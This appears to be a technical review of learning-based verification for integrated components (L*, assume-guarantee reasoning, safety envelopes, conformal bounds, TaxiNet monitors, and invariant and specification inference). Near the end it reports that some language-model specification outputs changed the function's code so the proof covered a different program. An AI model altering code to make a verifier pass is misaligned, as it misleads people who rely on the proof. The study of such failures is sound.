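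Suppose exploration of the anaesthesia machine stopped after covering r t t. A controller built from the resulting model can let the laser fire for two time steps after a request and must then shut it off, because the model allows the oxygen to rise at the third. That limit is correct for this machine. If the timeout were 600 time steps, the controller would still shut the laser off after two, and the laser would be safe but almost useless until somebody explored further.

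Holotescu reduces exploration by steering the components only through behaviour that matters for the stated property. Her program, BASYL, can run all the components together and learn each one's model from its share of the messages, or explore each component separately alongside the models of the others. It can also try repeated cycles of messages first, because a controller will not let the system repeat a cycle indefinitely unless it has learned that the cycle leads back to its beginning. Her case studies include a protocol for logging in to several services at once, a product data system and home automation.

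Any method that relies on runs needs some assumption to leave a possible event out of the model. If the anaesthesia machine is deterministic, a single run of r t t shows that the oxygen stays low for two time steps. If its messages also depend on delays inside the device, the oxygen could stay low for both steps in 999 runs and rise early in the thousandth. The learner then needs a rule for how many runs without an event are enough to leave it out, and the safety of the controller depends on that rule.

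The controller is also safe only with respect to the property it was given. It could keep the beam out of enriched oxygen by blocking the anaesthetist's command to raise the oxygen, which would satisfy the fire requirement but might suffocate the patient. The integrator therefore has to state the patient's need for oxygen as a requirement too.

### Learning an assumption instead of a component

All these methods learn about a component that has no model, but verification researchers also use L* in systems whose components all have models. Joining many models produces so many combinations of states that a model checker runs out of memory. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combinations, but it requires finding the right assumption. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses L* to find it.

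The verification uses a rule with two premises. M₁ and M₂ are the models of the components, P is the requirement, and A is an assumption about M₂, expressed as a state machine.

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: whenever the surroundings of M₁ behave as A allows, the system meets P.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ behaves as A allows, whatever its surroundings do.

The two premises imply that M₁ and M₂ meet P when they run together. The assumption must be strict enough for the first premise to hold and loose enough for the second. It is useful if it is much smaller than M₂.

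With the laser as M₁ and the three-state model of the anaesthesia machine as M₂, the search for A could go as follows for N = 2. Suppose L* first proposes that the machine may do anything. The model checker finds that the first premise fails, because a machine that answers r t with L H would cause a fire. The proposal is too loose. Suppose L* next proposes that the machine never outputs H. The first premise now holds, but the second fails because the machine outputs H before any request arrives. The program simulates this behaviour on the laser model and finds that the beam is off at that point. The behaviour is therefore harmless, and the proposal is too strict. A later proposal allows H except during the two time steps after a request. Both premises then hold, which proves the requirement.

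For N = 3, the corresponding assumption would forbid H during the three time steps after a request. The second premise fails on the input sequence r t t t, with outputs L L L H. In the simulation, the beam is on when the oxygen rises, so the program reports a real violation.

Cobleigh and colleagues prove that this search always ends with the correct answer. There is a *weakest assumption*, which allows exactly the behaviour of the surroundings under which M₁ meets P. L* approaches it by proposing assumptions of increasing size, but the search often stops earlier, because a stricter assumption may be enough for the given M₂.

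A verdict reached with a learned assumption is as certain as any other model checking result. The source of answers to a learner's queries is called its *teacher*. Here the teacher is a model checker that examines complete models, so it answers equivalence queries exactly, and a wrong guess from L* can waste time but cannot lead to a wrong verdict. When L* learns a sealed anaesthesia machine, the teacher is a set of tests, which a wrong guess can pass. Both activities are called learning-based verification, but the second does not give the certainty of the first. If the integrator learns M₂ from the sealed machine and uses it in the rule, the resulting proof is about the learned model, and it applies to the machine only as far as the model matches the machine.

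### How much the learned assumptions save

Cobleigh and colleagues tried their program on the design of the software that executes plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. The requirement was that one part of the software must not read a shared variable again before another part has cleared it. L* produced assumptions with 1, 2, 3 and 5 states, and the program used the last one to show that the design violated the requirement. The model checker never had to store more than 464 states at once, compared with 3,630 when checking the two parts together. But the search took 8.6 seconds, and the direct check took 0.5.

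The program used less memory but took more time, which is worthwhile only if the direct check does not fit into memory. In *Learning to divide and conquer* (2008), Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues looked for the point at which the direct check stops fitting. One of their models describes flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources and the rover must not drive and communicate at the same time. The table shows the largest assumption and the running times as the number of users grows.

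| Users | States in the largest assumption | Time with learned assumptions | Time for the direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 14 | 91.8 s | Out of memory |

Each additional user roughly triples the time verification takes with learned assumptions. The direct check takes about 19 times as long when the fifth user is added, and with six users only verification with learned assumptions produces an answer.

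These results depend on an improvement over the 2003 version, in which every assumption had to include every message that passes between the parts. The improved program starts with the messages in the requirement and adds others when it needs them. In an example with a server and two clients that share a resource, the assumption has eight states when it uses all eight messages, but three when it uses only the four for granting and cancelling a reservation. A pass with the smaller set is still a proof, but a violation may be due to the missing messages, so the program checks it again with the full set before reporting it. Without the improvement, the program finished only one of the 16 cases in these experiments within its limits.

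With learned assumptions, the program finished 13 of the 16 cases. The direct check finished 15 and was faster in each of them. With learned assumptions, the program could not finish checking one requirement on a graphical user interface whose model had three to five repeated parts, although the direct check took less than two seconds. Learning the assumption helped only in the case of the rover model with six users.

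The researchers deliberately chose difficult requirements for two models, one of the user interface and one of a self-service petrol station. They report that an earlier study by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke checked thirteen requirements on these models, and that learning did better than the direct check for most of them, often with a single-state assumption. That study also searched for the best way to split each system into two halves. An integrator would have to find a good split before saving anything, and a system made from bought parts may not allow one because the suppliers have set its natural boundaries.

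An integrator who has all the models for two or three small devices should simply check them together. The anaesthesia machine and the laser have only a handful of combined states, but an operating theatre with a dozen devices, each with a few hundred states, might badly need assumptions.

### Promises that depend on each other

The rule with two premises proves A about the machine without assuming anything about the laser. But sometimes each component's guarantee holds only if the other's does. For example, the laser might repeat its request only as long as it reads L, while the machine keeps the oxygen low only as long as requests arrive at least every two time steps.

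The argument for the pair is by induction over time steps. The machine answers the first request with L, whatever happened before. If both promises have held up to some time step, the laser has read only L, so it sends its next request in time. The machine has also received its requests in time, so it keeps the oxygen low at the next step. Both promises therefore hold at every step. Rushby's 2011 rule has this circular form, and it holds only under technical conditions, partly because the first step must assume nothing.

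*Automatic Circular Assume Guarantee Model Checker* is a program that finds such promises automatically, using algorithms from a 2024 paper by Ocan Sankur. It uses passive learning, which, like state merging, makes no queries. It handles several components directly, whereas the rule with two premises has to split them into two groups and then split again. The program can check finite runs, with state machines as the assumptions, or infinite runs, with assumptions written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Checking infinite runs lets it handle a requirement that a message eventually gets through.

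State merging produced a wrong model of the sealed anaesthesia machine. In Sankur's method, however, the learner's weakness does no harm, because a model checker verifies each learned promise against complete models of the components.

### A sealed component on one side

An integrator who has a supplied model of the laser but none of the anaesthesia machine can still use part of this method. Cobleigh and colleagues point out that L* can learn the weakest assumption of M₁, here the laser, without M₂. The model checker can still verify the first premise exactly, because that premise involves only the laser, the requirement and the proposed assumption. It cannot check the second premise without a model of the anaesthesia machine. Conformance testing, for example with the W-method, can instead look for behaviour that the proposed assumption forbids but the laser could tolerate.

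If these tests miss something, the assumption is stricter than necessary. The integrator may then reject an anaesthesia machine that would have been safe, but the model checker has still proved that any machine that satisfies the assumption is safe with this laser. These tests run on the model of the laser, so a million of them take little computing time and endanger nobody.

The integrator still has to establish that the real machine satisfies the assumption, and the evidence again consists of runs on a sealed device. But the assumption reduces what the integrator has to test. For the laser that repeats r every two time steps, it concerns only how the machine responds to r t t r t t and so on. If the machine has at most three states, nine inputs from a reset are enough to show whether it satisfies the assumption during a continuous operation of any length, by the same counting argument that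 Xie and Dang use. If nobody knows how many states the machine has, nine answers of L cover only three rounds of the laser's cycle, and the integrator needs a run as long as the longest operation.

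## Learning limits for continuous and neural-network components

The methods so far suit a component that accepts a few symbols and always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Sensors, physical processes and neural networks do not fit this description. After a real request, the oxygen in a patient's throat falls gradually, and a sensor measures it with an error that varies between readings. If the same query returns 24.1 per cent on one run and 24.3 on the next, L* has two answers for one entry of its table. Rounding the readings to L and H removes most of these contradictions, but it hides small changes, and readings near the boundary still switch between the two symbols.

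Finer intervals lose less information, but the number of states grows quickly. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The controller and the aircraft together have 99 states when the aircraft's sideways position is divided into three intervals, and 92,709 when it is divided into 101.

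The camera's neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fitted to examples, is difficult to model because of its inputs. It takes one picture and returns an estimate of the aircraft's position, so a state machine for it would need only one state but a transition for every possible picture. Even for grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 256^10,000 possibilities. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show an aircraft three metres to the right of the line either, so there is no precise requirement to prove about the network alone.

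The integrator therefore has to settle for something weaker than a full model of the component, such as limits on the readings, a simplified model with a bound on its error, or a condition on the network's outputs.

### Limits learned from normal runs

*Safety Envelope for Security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) describes learning limits for a robot vehicle to detect spoofing, in which an attacker replaces a sensor's readings with false values. The researchers had no model of the vehicle or of its sensors' noise, but they could drive it while nobody was attacking it. A *safety envelope* is a region that should contain every state the system reaches under normal conditions, and software raises an alarm when the readings leave it. Rushby, a co-author, gave such limits a place in self-integrating systems in his 2016 paper.

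Suppose a vehicle has two speed sensors, a and b, and three samples give the pairs (1.0, 1.1), (2.0, 1.9) and (3.0, 3.1). The learning procedure looks for weighted sums of the readings that stay close to zero. It writes the samples as the rows of a matrix Y and computes the eigenvectors of YᵀY, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. For an eigenvector v of length one, the entries of Yv are the values of the weighted sum in the samples, and the eigenvalue is the sum of their squares. A small eigenvalue therefore means that the weighted sum stays close to zero in every sample.

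Here the smaller eigenvalue is 0.013 and belongs to the sum 0.71a − 0.70b. Its lowest and highest values in the samples, −0.06 and 0.09, become its limits. The larger eigenvalue is 28.4 and belongs to 0.70a + 0.71b, which ranges from 1.5 to 4.3 in the samples. The procedure discards this second sum because it reflects only how fast the vehicle happened to travel. Limits on it would raise an alarm when both sensors correctly read 5. With limits on the first sum only, that reading passes, while a = 3 and b = 2 give 0.73 and raise an alarm.

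The relations between sensors depend on the situation, such as standing still or turning. The program therefore reads the samples in order and learns a new set of limits when several samples in a row fall clearly outside all the existing ones. If a sample falls only slightly outside, it widens the nearest limits.

Tiwari and colleagues learned an envelope from about 800 seconds of driving. They then added a constant offset to one sensor's values at a time in a separate recording of about 200 seconds.

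| Falsified reading | Smallest offset detected | Largest offset missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position from GPS | about 8 m | about 0.8 m |
| Speed from the wheels | 1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Turning rate from the wheels | 3 rad/s | 1 rad/s |
| Acceleration from the inertial sensor | 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Turning rate from the inertial sensor | none | 100 rad/s |

In the last row, the vehicle reports that it is spinning 16 times a second. The inertial sensor produces large spikes even in normal driving, so in many situations no relation involving the turning rate had a small enough eigenvalue, and the program left the turning rate out. When the researchers relaxed the threshold to include it, the detector treated ordinary spikes as attacks. Relating states half a second apart instead of a tenth of a second worked better because the program then averages more readings. This version detected a false turning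 rate of 5 rad/s and raised no false alarms.

The learned relations also differed from the ones an engineer would write down. The acceleration calculated from the wheels should equal the acceleration from the inertial sensor, but in one situation the sensor's value was almost five times as large. Noise, the mounting of the sensor, uneven ground and simplifications in the calculation all contribute to such differences. A hand-written rule that the two must agree would have raised alarms in normal driving, so learning helped here.

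The evidence on false alarms is thin. The standard detector raised none in the 200-second test, but a detector that averaged 54 an hour at random moments would have a 5 per cent chance of raising none in a test that short. A variant that searched for relations among all the readings at once raised about three in the same test, a rate of 54 an hour.

An alarm means that the readings have left the limits learned from the training runs. The cause may be an attack, a broken sensor or a normal situation that the training did not include. Tiwari and colleagues expect many false alarms if a vehicle learns its limits on a road and then drives on sand or with a heavy load. They suggest learning new limits on the spot, provided that the vehicle is not under attack at the time. Connecting a component to a new system is the same kind of change. If an integrator learned limits for the anaesthesia machine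 from ordinary operations, the first laser to send a request every time step might set off alarms even though the machine was working correctly.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. The researchers define an envelope as an over-approximation of the normal states, but the procedure guarantees only that the envelope contains its training samples. Despite its name, the envelope also describes usual states, which are not necessarily safe. If the training runs included high oxygen with the laser's power on, the learned limits would allow that combination.

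### A simplified model with an error bound

To prove that the laser fires only in low oxygen, an integrator needs a prediction as well as limits. Suppose measurements on an artificial lung suggest that the oxygen concentration t seconds after a request is 21 + 39e^(−t/10) per cent, falling from 60 per cent towards 21. Such a simplified model of the real process is called a *surrogate*. If the beam is safe below 30 per cent, the laser can fire safely after 14.7 seconds according to this surrogate, which is only approximate.

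*Conformal prediction* turns measured errors into a bound on the next error without any assumption about how the component works inside:

1. The integrator fits the surrogate and then leaves it unchanged.
2. The integrator makes 199 new runs and records, for each, the largest difference between prediction and measurement during the whole run.
3. The integrator sorts the 199 errors and takes the 190th smallest as the bound.

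The error in the next run stays within this bound with probability at least 95 per cent if the 200 runs, including the next one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next run's error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are sorted, and it stays within the bound if it takes one of the lowest 190 (190/200 = 0.95). For n earlier runs and an allowed failure probability α, the position of the bound is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

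If the 190th error is 2 percentage points, the laser must wait until the surrogate predicts at most 28 per cent, which happens after 17.2 seconds. A model checker can use the surrogate with this margin like an over-approximation, except that the result holds only with the stated probability.

A failure in one operation out of twenty is far too frequent for a laser in a patient's throat, and stricter bounds need more runs. A bound that holds with probability 99.9 per cent requires at least 999 runs, and one that fails once in a million requires at least 999,999. The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 199 runs the integrator might have drawn. For about 4 per cent of those sets, the bound covers less than 92 per cent of later runs, and the integrator cannot tell from the 199 errors whether their set is one of them.

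Integration can break the exchangeability assumption. The laser sends the machine inputs that the calibration never used, or uses the same inputs in different proportions, so the next run is no longer exchangeable with the 199 calibration runs. Nine of the 199 errors lie beyond the bound. Suppose all nine came from runs that began with a lung full of pure oxygen, which takes longer to clear. If the new system always starts this way, the error may exceed the bound in nearly every operation, even though the integrator calibrated it correctly.

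A partial guarantee still holds if the integrator can limit the change. If no kind of run is more than three times as frequent in the new system as it was in calibration, the error exceeds the bound in at most 15 per cent of runs, three times the original 5. There is no such limit for a kind of run that the calibration never included. Calibrating with the assembled system, firing the beam at a test target, is more reliable. But if the integrator then shortens the waiting time because the errors were small, the machine receives requests on a different schedule, and the integrator has to calibrate again.

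A surrogate for a camera would have to simulate the camera's pictures. Researchers have trained generative models, networks that produce artificial pictures, to do this, but Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the approach gives no guarantee about the real camera.

### What a taxiing controller needs from its camera network

Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the proof. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line, and a conventional controller steers by these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

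The method treats the camera and network as the unknown component in assume-guarantee reasoning. It calculates the weakest assumption about them from the models of the controller and the aircraft, without using L*. A program first checks the two models with perfect estimates, to expose any faults in the controller, and finds none. It then lets the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and traces every failure back to the last estimate that could have prevented it. The sequences of estimates that never lead to a failure form the assumption.

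With three positions and three headings there are nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. If the aircraft is in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and a wrong estimate makes it turn right, the model then places it in the right-hand third, pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning further right would break the limit on the angle. The next estimate must therefore make the controller turn left, and three of the nine do. One is correct, one wrongly puts the aircraft in the centre, and one wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. The network can thus make some errors without endangering the aircraft, and developers can test it on labelled pictures against this looser standard.

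The proof shows that the modelled aircraft stays safe with any camera and network whose outputs satisfy the assumption. It leaves open whether TaxiNet does so, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible to prove. They instead propose a run-time monitor that checks the network's outputs against the assumption and can stop the aircraft before the controller acts on a dangerous estimate.

Such a monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they also calculate an assumption about the estimates alone. This assumption has 7 states with three positions and 301 with 101 positions, which in both cases is exactly the number of combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The modelled aircraft starts from a known point and responds perfectly to every command, so the commands that the estimates cause determine where it is. A real aircraft may start slightly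 to one side or slide on a wet surface. The monitor would then have the wrong position for the aircraft, and the guarantee would fail without warning.

The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 pictures and calculated that the probability of the monitor intervening approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. By the rates they list, an aircraft in the centre and pointing straight ahead has a 0.29 probability of receiving an estimate that turns it right, mostly because the network reports that it is pointing left. The next estimate then triggers the monitor with probability 0.26, so about 8 per cent of runs would end at the second estimate. Stopping is usually acceptable on a taxiway, but the method would be harder to apply to an aircraft in flight.

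### Measured error rates in place of the network

The error rates can also replace the network in the verification. For each true position and heading, a table gives the proportion of test pictures for which the network returned each estimate. Combining the table with the controller and the aircraft yields a *Markov chain*, a state machine whose transitions have probabilities. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. This method works for a network of any size and does not require a model of the camera.

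The result depends heavily on which pictures go into the table. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over two consecutive stretches of 20 time steps. The figures below are worst cases over all starting conditions that meet the description with at least 90 per cent probability.

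| Light in the two stretches | Starts on the line, pointing along it | Starts near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% | 46.2% |

For an aircraft that starts on the line, the single table gives a probability of failure about ten times too high in bright conditions and little more than half the correct value in darkness. Using the table assumes that the lighting is redrawn at random at every time step, but darkness lasts. An integrator who received only a network's overall accuracy could not discover this.

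Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. For each condition, they calculate once how a stretch of 20 steps changes the probabilities of the aircraft's states. They look for a constraint on these probabilities that, if it holds at the start of a stretch, also holds at its end as long as the aircraft has not failed. If, under every condition, a stretch that starts within the constraint fails with probability at most e, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)^k. With e = 0.01 and 50 stretches, that is 39.5 per cent. The bound is not tight, so the true risk may be much lower.

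The same method can uncover weaknesses that an average would hide. A simulated race car that steers by laser distance measurements had a worst-case failure probability of 33.8 per cent over four left turns in a row and 6.9 per cent over four right turns in a row. Watson and colleagues suggest that a designer might accept the car on a clockwise track but should rework it before using it on an anticlockwise one.

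The calculated probabilities are exact for the Markov chain, but two features of the chain may not match the real network. First, the chain gives probability zero to any error that never occurred in the test pictures. For instance, in the table that Păsăreanu and colleagues list, the network never puts its estimate in the right-hand third when the aircraft is in the left-hand third. Yet 300 pictures without a particular error are compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent. Second, the chain draws each estimate independently of the previous one, given the aircraft's state and the light. Consecutive pictures show nearly the same piece of taxiway, so a shadow that causes one error will probably cause another, and repeated errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. Separate tables for bright and dark pictures remove only the part of this dependence that comes from the light.

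As with the conformal bound, the test pictures have to resemble the ones the network will receive in operation. A different camera, a new airport or fog would require new measurements.

### Intervals chosen from the data

When a numerical component has a few distinct operating states, as is often the case, a state machine may still be useful if somebody can choose suitable intervals for its values. With earlier learners, the people who built the abstraction layer chose the intervals. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) describes MELA, which chooses them from recordings.

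One of the two systems used to test MELA is a commercial program that monitors the traffic through a network router for attacks. It is always in one of five states, from "safe" to "alert". MELA first selects the inputs that the requirements mention and those that best predict the state. For each numerical input, it learns a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no conditions that predicts the state from the value. The thresholds in the tree become the boundaries of the intervals. For the number of connections, the tree gave three intervals: below 454, from 454 to 3,499, and 3,500 or more. MELA replaces each number in the recordings with a symbol for its interval, then applies state merging with von Berg and Aichernig's program.

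Intervals that are too wide can make two recordings contradict each other, with the same symbols leading to different states. MELA then splits the intervals further, up to a limit. If contradictions remain, it deletes the recordings that conflict with the most others. Ayoughi and colleagues deleted only 0.1 per cent of recordings, and they attribute the remaining conflicts to noise. For assurance, though, deleted recordings are worth checking, because a rare fault would also appear as a run that contradicts the rest.

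The second test system is a simulated autopilot that must bring an aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds. Over 15 comparisons on the two systems, MELA's models had on average 49 per cent fewer states and transitions than the comparison method's models and were 42 per cent more accurate on new runs. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in nine comparisons. In an extreme case, MELA needed 3 states and the other method needed 290.

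Ayoughi and colleagues call the comparison method expertise-based, but the experts and system documents determined only which inputs to use. The method divided each input's range into intervals of equal width. For the autopilot's throttle, every recorded value fell into one interval, so the resulting models contained no information about the throttle. The experiment therefore shows that MELA chooses better boundaries than equal-width division does, but it does not compare MELA with an engineer who knows the system and sets the boundaries by hand.

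The accuracy figures also rest on uneven evidence. Seven of the nine models of the network program reached 100 per cent on 500 test runs, but these runs were much shorter than the recordings used for learning. The autopilot's three climbing models also reached 100 per cent, but on only six test runs. A model that is wrong on 39 per cent of runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all six.

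A model checker then compared the learned models with the requirements. In these models, the network program does not respond to attacks that use few connections, which violates the requirement as written. An expert on the system considered this correct behaviour, because such attacks do not disturb users. Every model satisfied the requirement that the program leave the alert state step by step when an attack ends, but only because no recording showed an attack ending while the program was in that state. MELA reports such results separately as "vacuously satisfied", and an integrator should read them as "not tested".

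For two of the 36 combinations of property, attack type and traffic level, models that used different inputs gave opposite verdicts. Ayoughi and colleagues note that two of the three models agreed in each case. Because all three models came from the same recordings, this agreement is weak evidence that the majority verdict is correct.

MELA's treatment of violations is riskier. When a learned model breaks a requirement, the program checks whether the original recordings break it too. If they do not, it attributes the violation to state merging and reports the requirement as satisfied. Its guarantee therefore covers only the recorded runs. A violating run that the merged model predicts but nobody has recorded may be a false alarm or a real fault. If the integrator can operate the component, black-box checking is a better way to tell which.

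## Specifications guessed from code, runs and documents

Most of the methods so far produce a whole model of a component, but an integrator often needs only a few separate statements, for example that the oxygen stays low for two time steps after a request. Programmers collect such statements in a *specification*. A *precondition* must hold when somebody calls a function, a *postcondition* is what the function then guarantees about its result, and an *invariant* holds every time the program reaches a certain point. Preconditions and postconditions are the assumptions and guarantees of assume-guarantee reasoning, written for a single function.

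Programs that infer specifications usually guess and check. One part proposes candidate properties, some of them wrong. Another part tries to refute or prove each candidate, and the program reports the ones that pass. How much an integrator can trust a reported property depends on the checker. Recorded runs can only refute a candidate, while a prover that has the component's source code can show that a candidate holds on every run.

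### Candidates that survive the test runs

Daikon, the best-known program of this kind, takes its guesses from a fixed list of templates, such as "this variable always has the same value". *Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* describes how it works:

1. Daikon adds instructions to the program that record the values of its variables.
2. It runs the program's tests.
3. It fills the templates with all the variables that can sensibly be compared.
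4. It deletes every candidate that a recorded value contradicts and reports the rest as *likely invariants*.

*DesCert* (2022) gives the example of a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently stored item first. Daikon finds that the index of the top item is never below −1, which is true on every possible run. Many of its other findings are true only of the tests. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) reports that Daikon proposed 62 loop invariants for a binary search, most of them false because the tests covered too little. From the four short recordings of the anaesthesia machine, Daikon would likewise infer that the oxygen stays low after the first request.

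Templates also limit what Daikon can express. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst (a co-creator of Daikon) and Kellogg (2026) replace them with a language model. Their tool, Oca, sends the model the source code around the beginning and end of each function and requests up to five candidate invariants for each place. It discards those that do not compile, adds the rest to the program as checks, and runs the project's tests. It reports each candidate that the tests evaluated at least once and never found false.

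In one example, a function converts a value to a required type. Oca reports that if the value already has a suitable type, the function returns it unchanged. Daikon reports only that the function does not change one internal variable. Oca's candidates are less restricted than Daikon's and can call any function in the program, so they can change the data they are supposed to check. When a test fails, Oca searches for the candidate responsible and disables it, but it misses changes that no test detects.

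To find out how many survivors were false in general, two of the researchers judged 50 properties from each program without knowing which program had produced them. They rejected 38 of Daikon's (76 per cent) and 9 of Oca's (18 per cent). Because the sample was small, Oca's true rate could plausibly lie between about 10 and 31 per cent. Even so, an integrator who accepted everything Oca reported would accept a good number of false properties and could not tell from the runs which ones they were.

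Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the properties help to find faults. They took 25 real bugs from the public collection Defects4J, inferred properties from the tests that did not reveal the bug, and then ran the tests that did. A bug counted as exposed if one of these tests contradicted a property that held throughout the corrected version. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon 4. The inputs that trigger each bug were already known, so the experiment evaluates only the properties, not the work of finding such inputs. Oca took 566 minutes of computing, plus about $55 for the language model, and Daikon took 2,817 minutes.

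### A specification for one short function

If the source code is available, a prover can replace the tests. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) studied this for short Java functions in *Spec-Harness*. One of the functions, changeCase, switches a letter between lowercase and uppercase and returns any other character unchanged.

In their setup, a coding agent (a language model that can run commands) receives the function, a short instruction file and a budget of ten commands. One command runs OpenJML, a program that translates the code and the specification into logical formulas and uses a solver to try to prove that no input violates them. Another scores the specification on examples, and a third submits the final version.

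A language model had written this candidate for changeCase:

- *Precondition:* the input lies between "A" and "z" in the character table.
- *Postcondition:* if the input is a lowercase letter, the output lies between "A" and "Z".

OpenJML accepts it. OpenJML would not have accepted the further claim that the output always differs from the input, because the precondition also allows the six characters between "Z" and "a", such as "[", which the function returns unchanged. The agent would then have had to delete or weaken that claim.

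Feedback from a prover is often unclear. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a failed proof can mean a wrong specification, wrong code or a prover that has reached its limits. Researchers have tried several remedies, some of which *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) summarises. AutoSpec uses the prover to discard wrong candidates. SpecGen uses fixed rules to change a failed candidate, because its developers found the raw error messages too abstract for a model to learn from. The method in *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) makes the model write down a concrete program state in which the proof fails, and only then attempt a repair.

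OpenJML accepts the candidate specification for changeCase, but the specification needs repair because it allows "b" to become "Q" and forbids inputs such as "+" that the function handles correctly. Misu and colleagues' scoring command is meant to reveal both defects. It takes inputs with known correct outputs, makes several wrong outputs for each, and uses the prover to check which of them the specification allows. For example, the inputs could be b, z, G, + and ~, and the wrong outputs could be the characters just before and after the correct one.

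| Specification | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Valid inputs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's candidate | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Exact postcondition, same precondition | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Exact postcondition, no precondition | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

The agent can infer from the low score for wrong outputs that it should strengthen the postcondition, and from the low score for valid inputs that it should weaken the precondition. An older measure, from the benchmark FormalBench, counts how many slightly changed versions of the function's code fail verification. The candidate scores 0.36 on this measure and 0.39 without its precondition, so an agent could not tell from the scores that it had just repaired one of two defects.

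### Accepted, strong enough and useful

Three measures of a specification's quality are whether a verifier accepts it, whether it is strong enough to exclude wrong programs, and whether it contains what the user needs. A specification can do well on one and badly on another, and the invented anaesthesia machine shows how much the results can differ. The last column concerns a laser that sends one request and then fires for two time steps.

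| Property | True of the machine | Excludes a machine that never restores high oxygen | Proves the laser safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always L or H | Yes | No | No |
| The output is H at the third time step after the last request | Yes | Yes | No |
| The output stays L for two time steps after a request | Yes | No | Yes |
| The output stays L for five time steps after a request | No | No | Yes |

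The property in the top row is trivially true, and a verifier accepts it as readily as the others. The last row is the dangerous one, because a prover given it as an assumption will approve the laser based on a false statement.

Trivial specifications are common in practice. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, from older programs and from six language models. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, including 1,888 outputs that were just the original code without any specification. In another 5.6 per cent, the model had changed the code, usually inside the function, so the proof applied to a different program. When they scored the specifications on test cases, only 35.6 per cent accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

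Houdini, a program that predates language models, often produces specifications that a verifier accepts but that are inadequate. It starts with many candidates from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. In one benchmark, the verifier OpenJML accepted Houdini's specifications for 94 per cent of the functions, more than for any language model, but only 2 per cent of the functions got an adequate specification. A verifier never refutes a precondition, because a precondition only restricts the caller, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 91 per cent of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the preconditions allowed no valid input, which made the postcondition trivially true.

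Daikon's specifications had the opposite weakness. For an absolute-value function, a typical postcondition was that if the input is one of three observed values, the output is one of three observed results.

The scores also help as feedback. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents either the verifier alone or the verifier and the scoring command, then judged the resulting specifications on test cases the agents had not seen. A specification counted as adequate if the verifier accepted it and it reached at least three quarters on both output scores. Each benchmark has 120 functions, and each agent ran once per function.

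| Agent | Benchmark | Adequate, without and with scores | Accepted by the verifier, without and with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| Codex | FormalBench sample | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench sample | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench sample | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

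The gains for Codex and Claude Code on SpecGenBench are too large to be due to chance, but the other three gains could be. Stronger specifications are harder to prove, and in 37 cases Claude Code submitted one that met the target on its examples but that OpenJML could not verify. An integrator can use such a specification only as a tested property. The scores are a rough guide, since they agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

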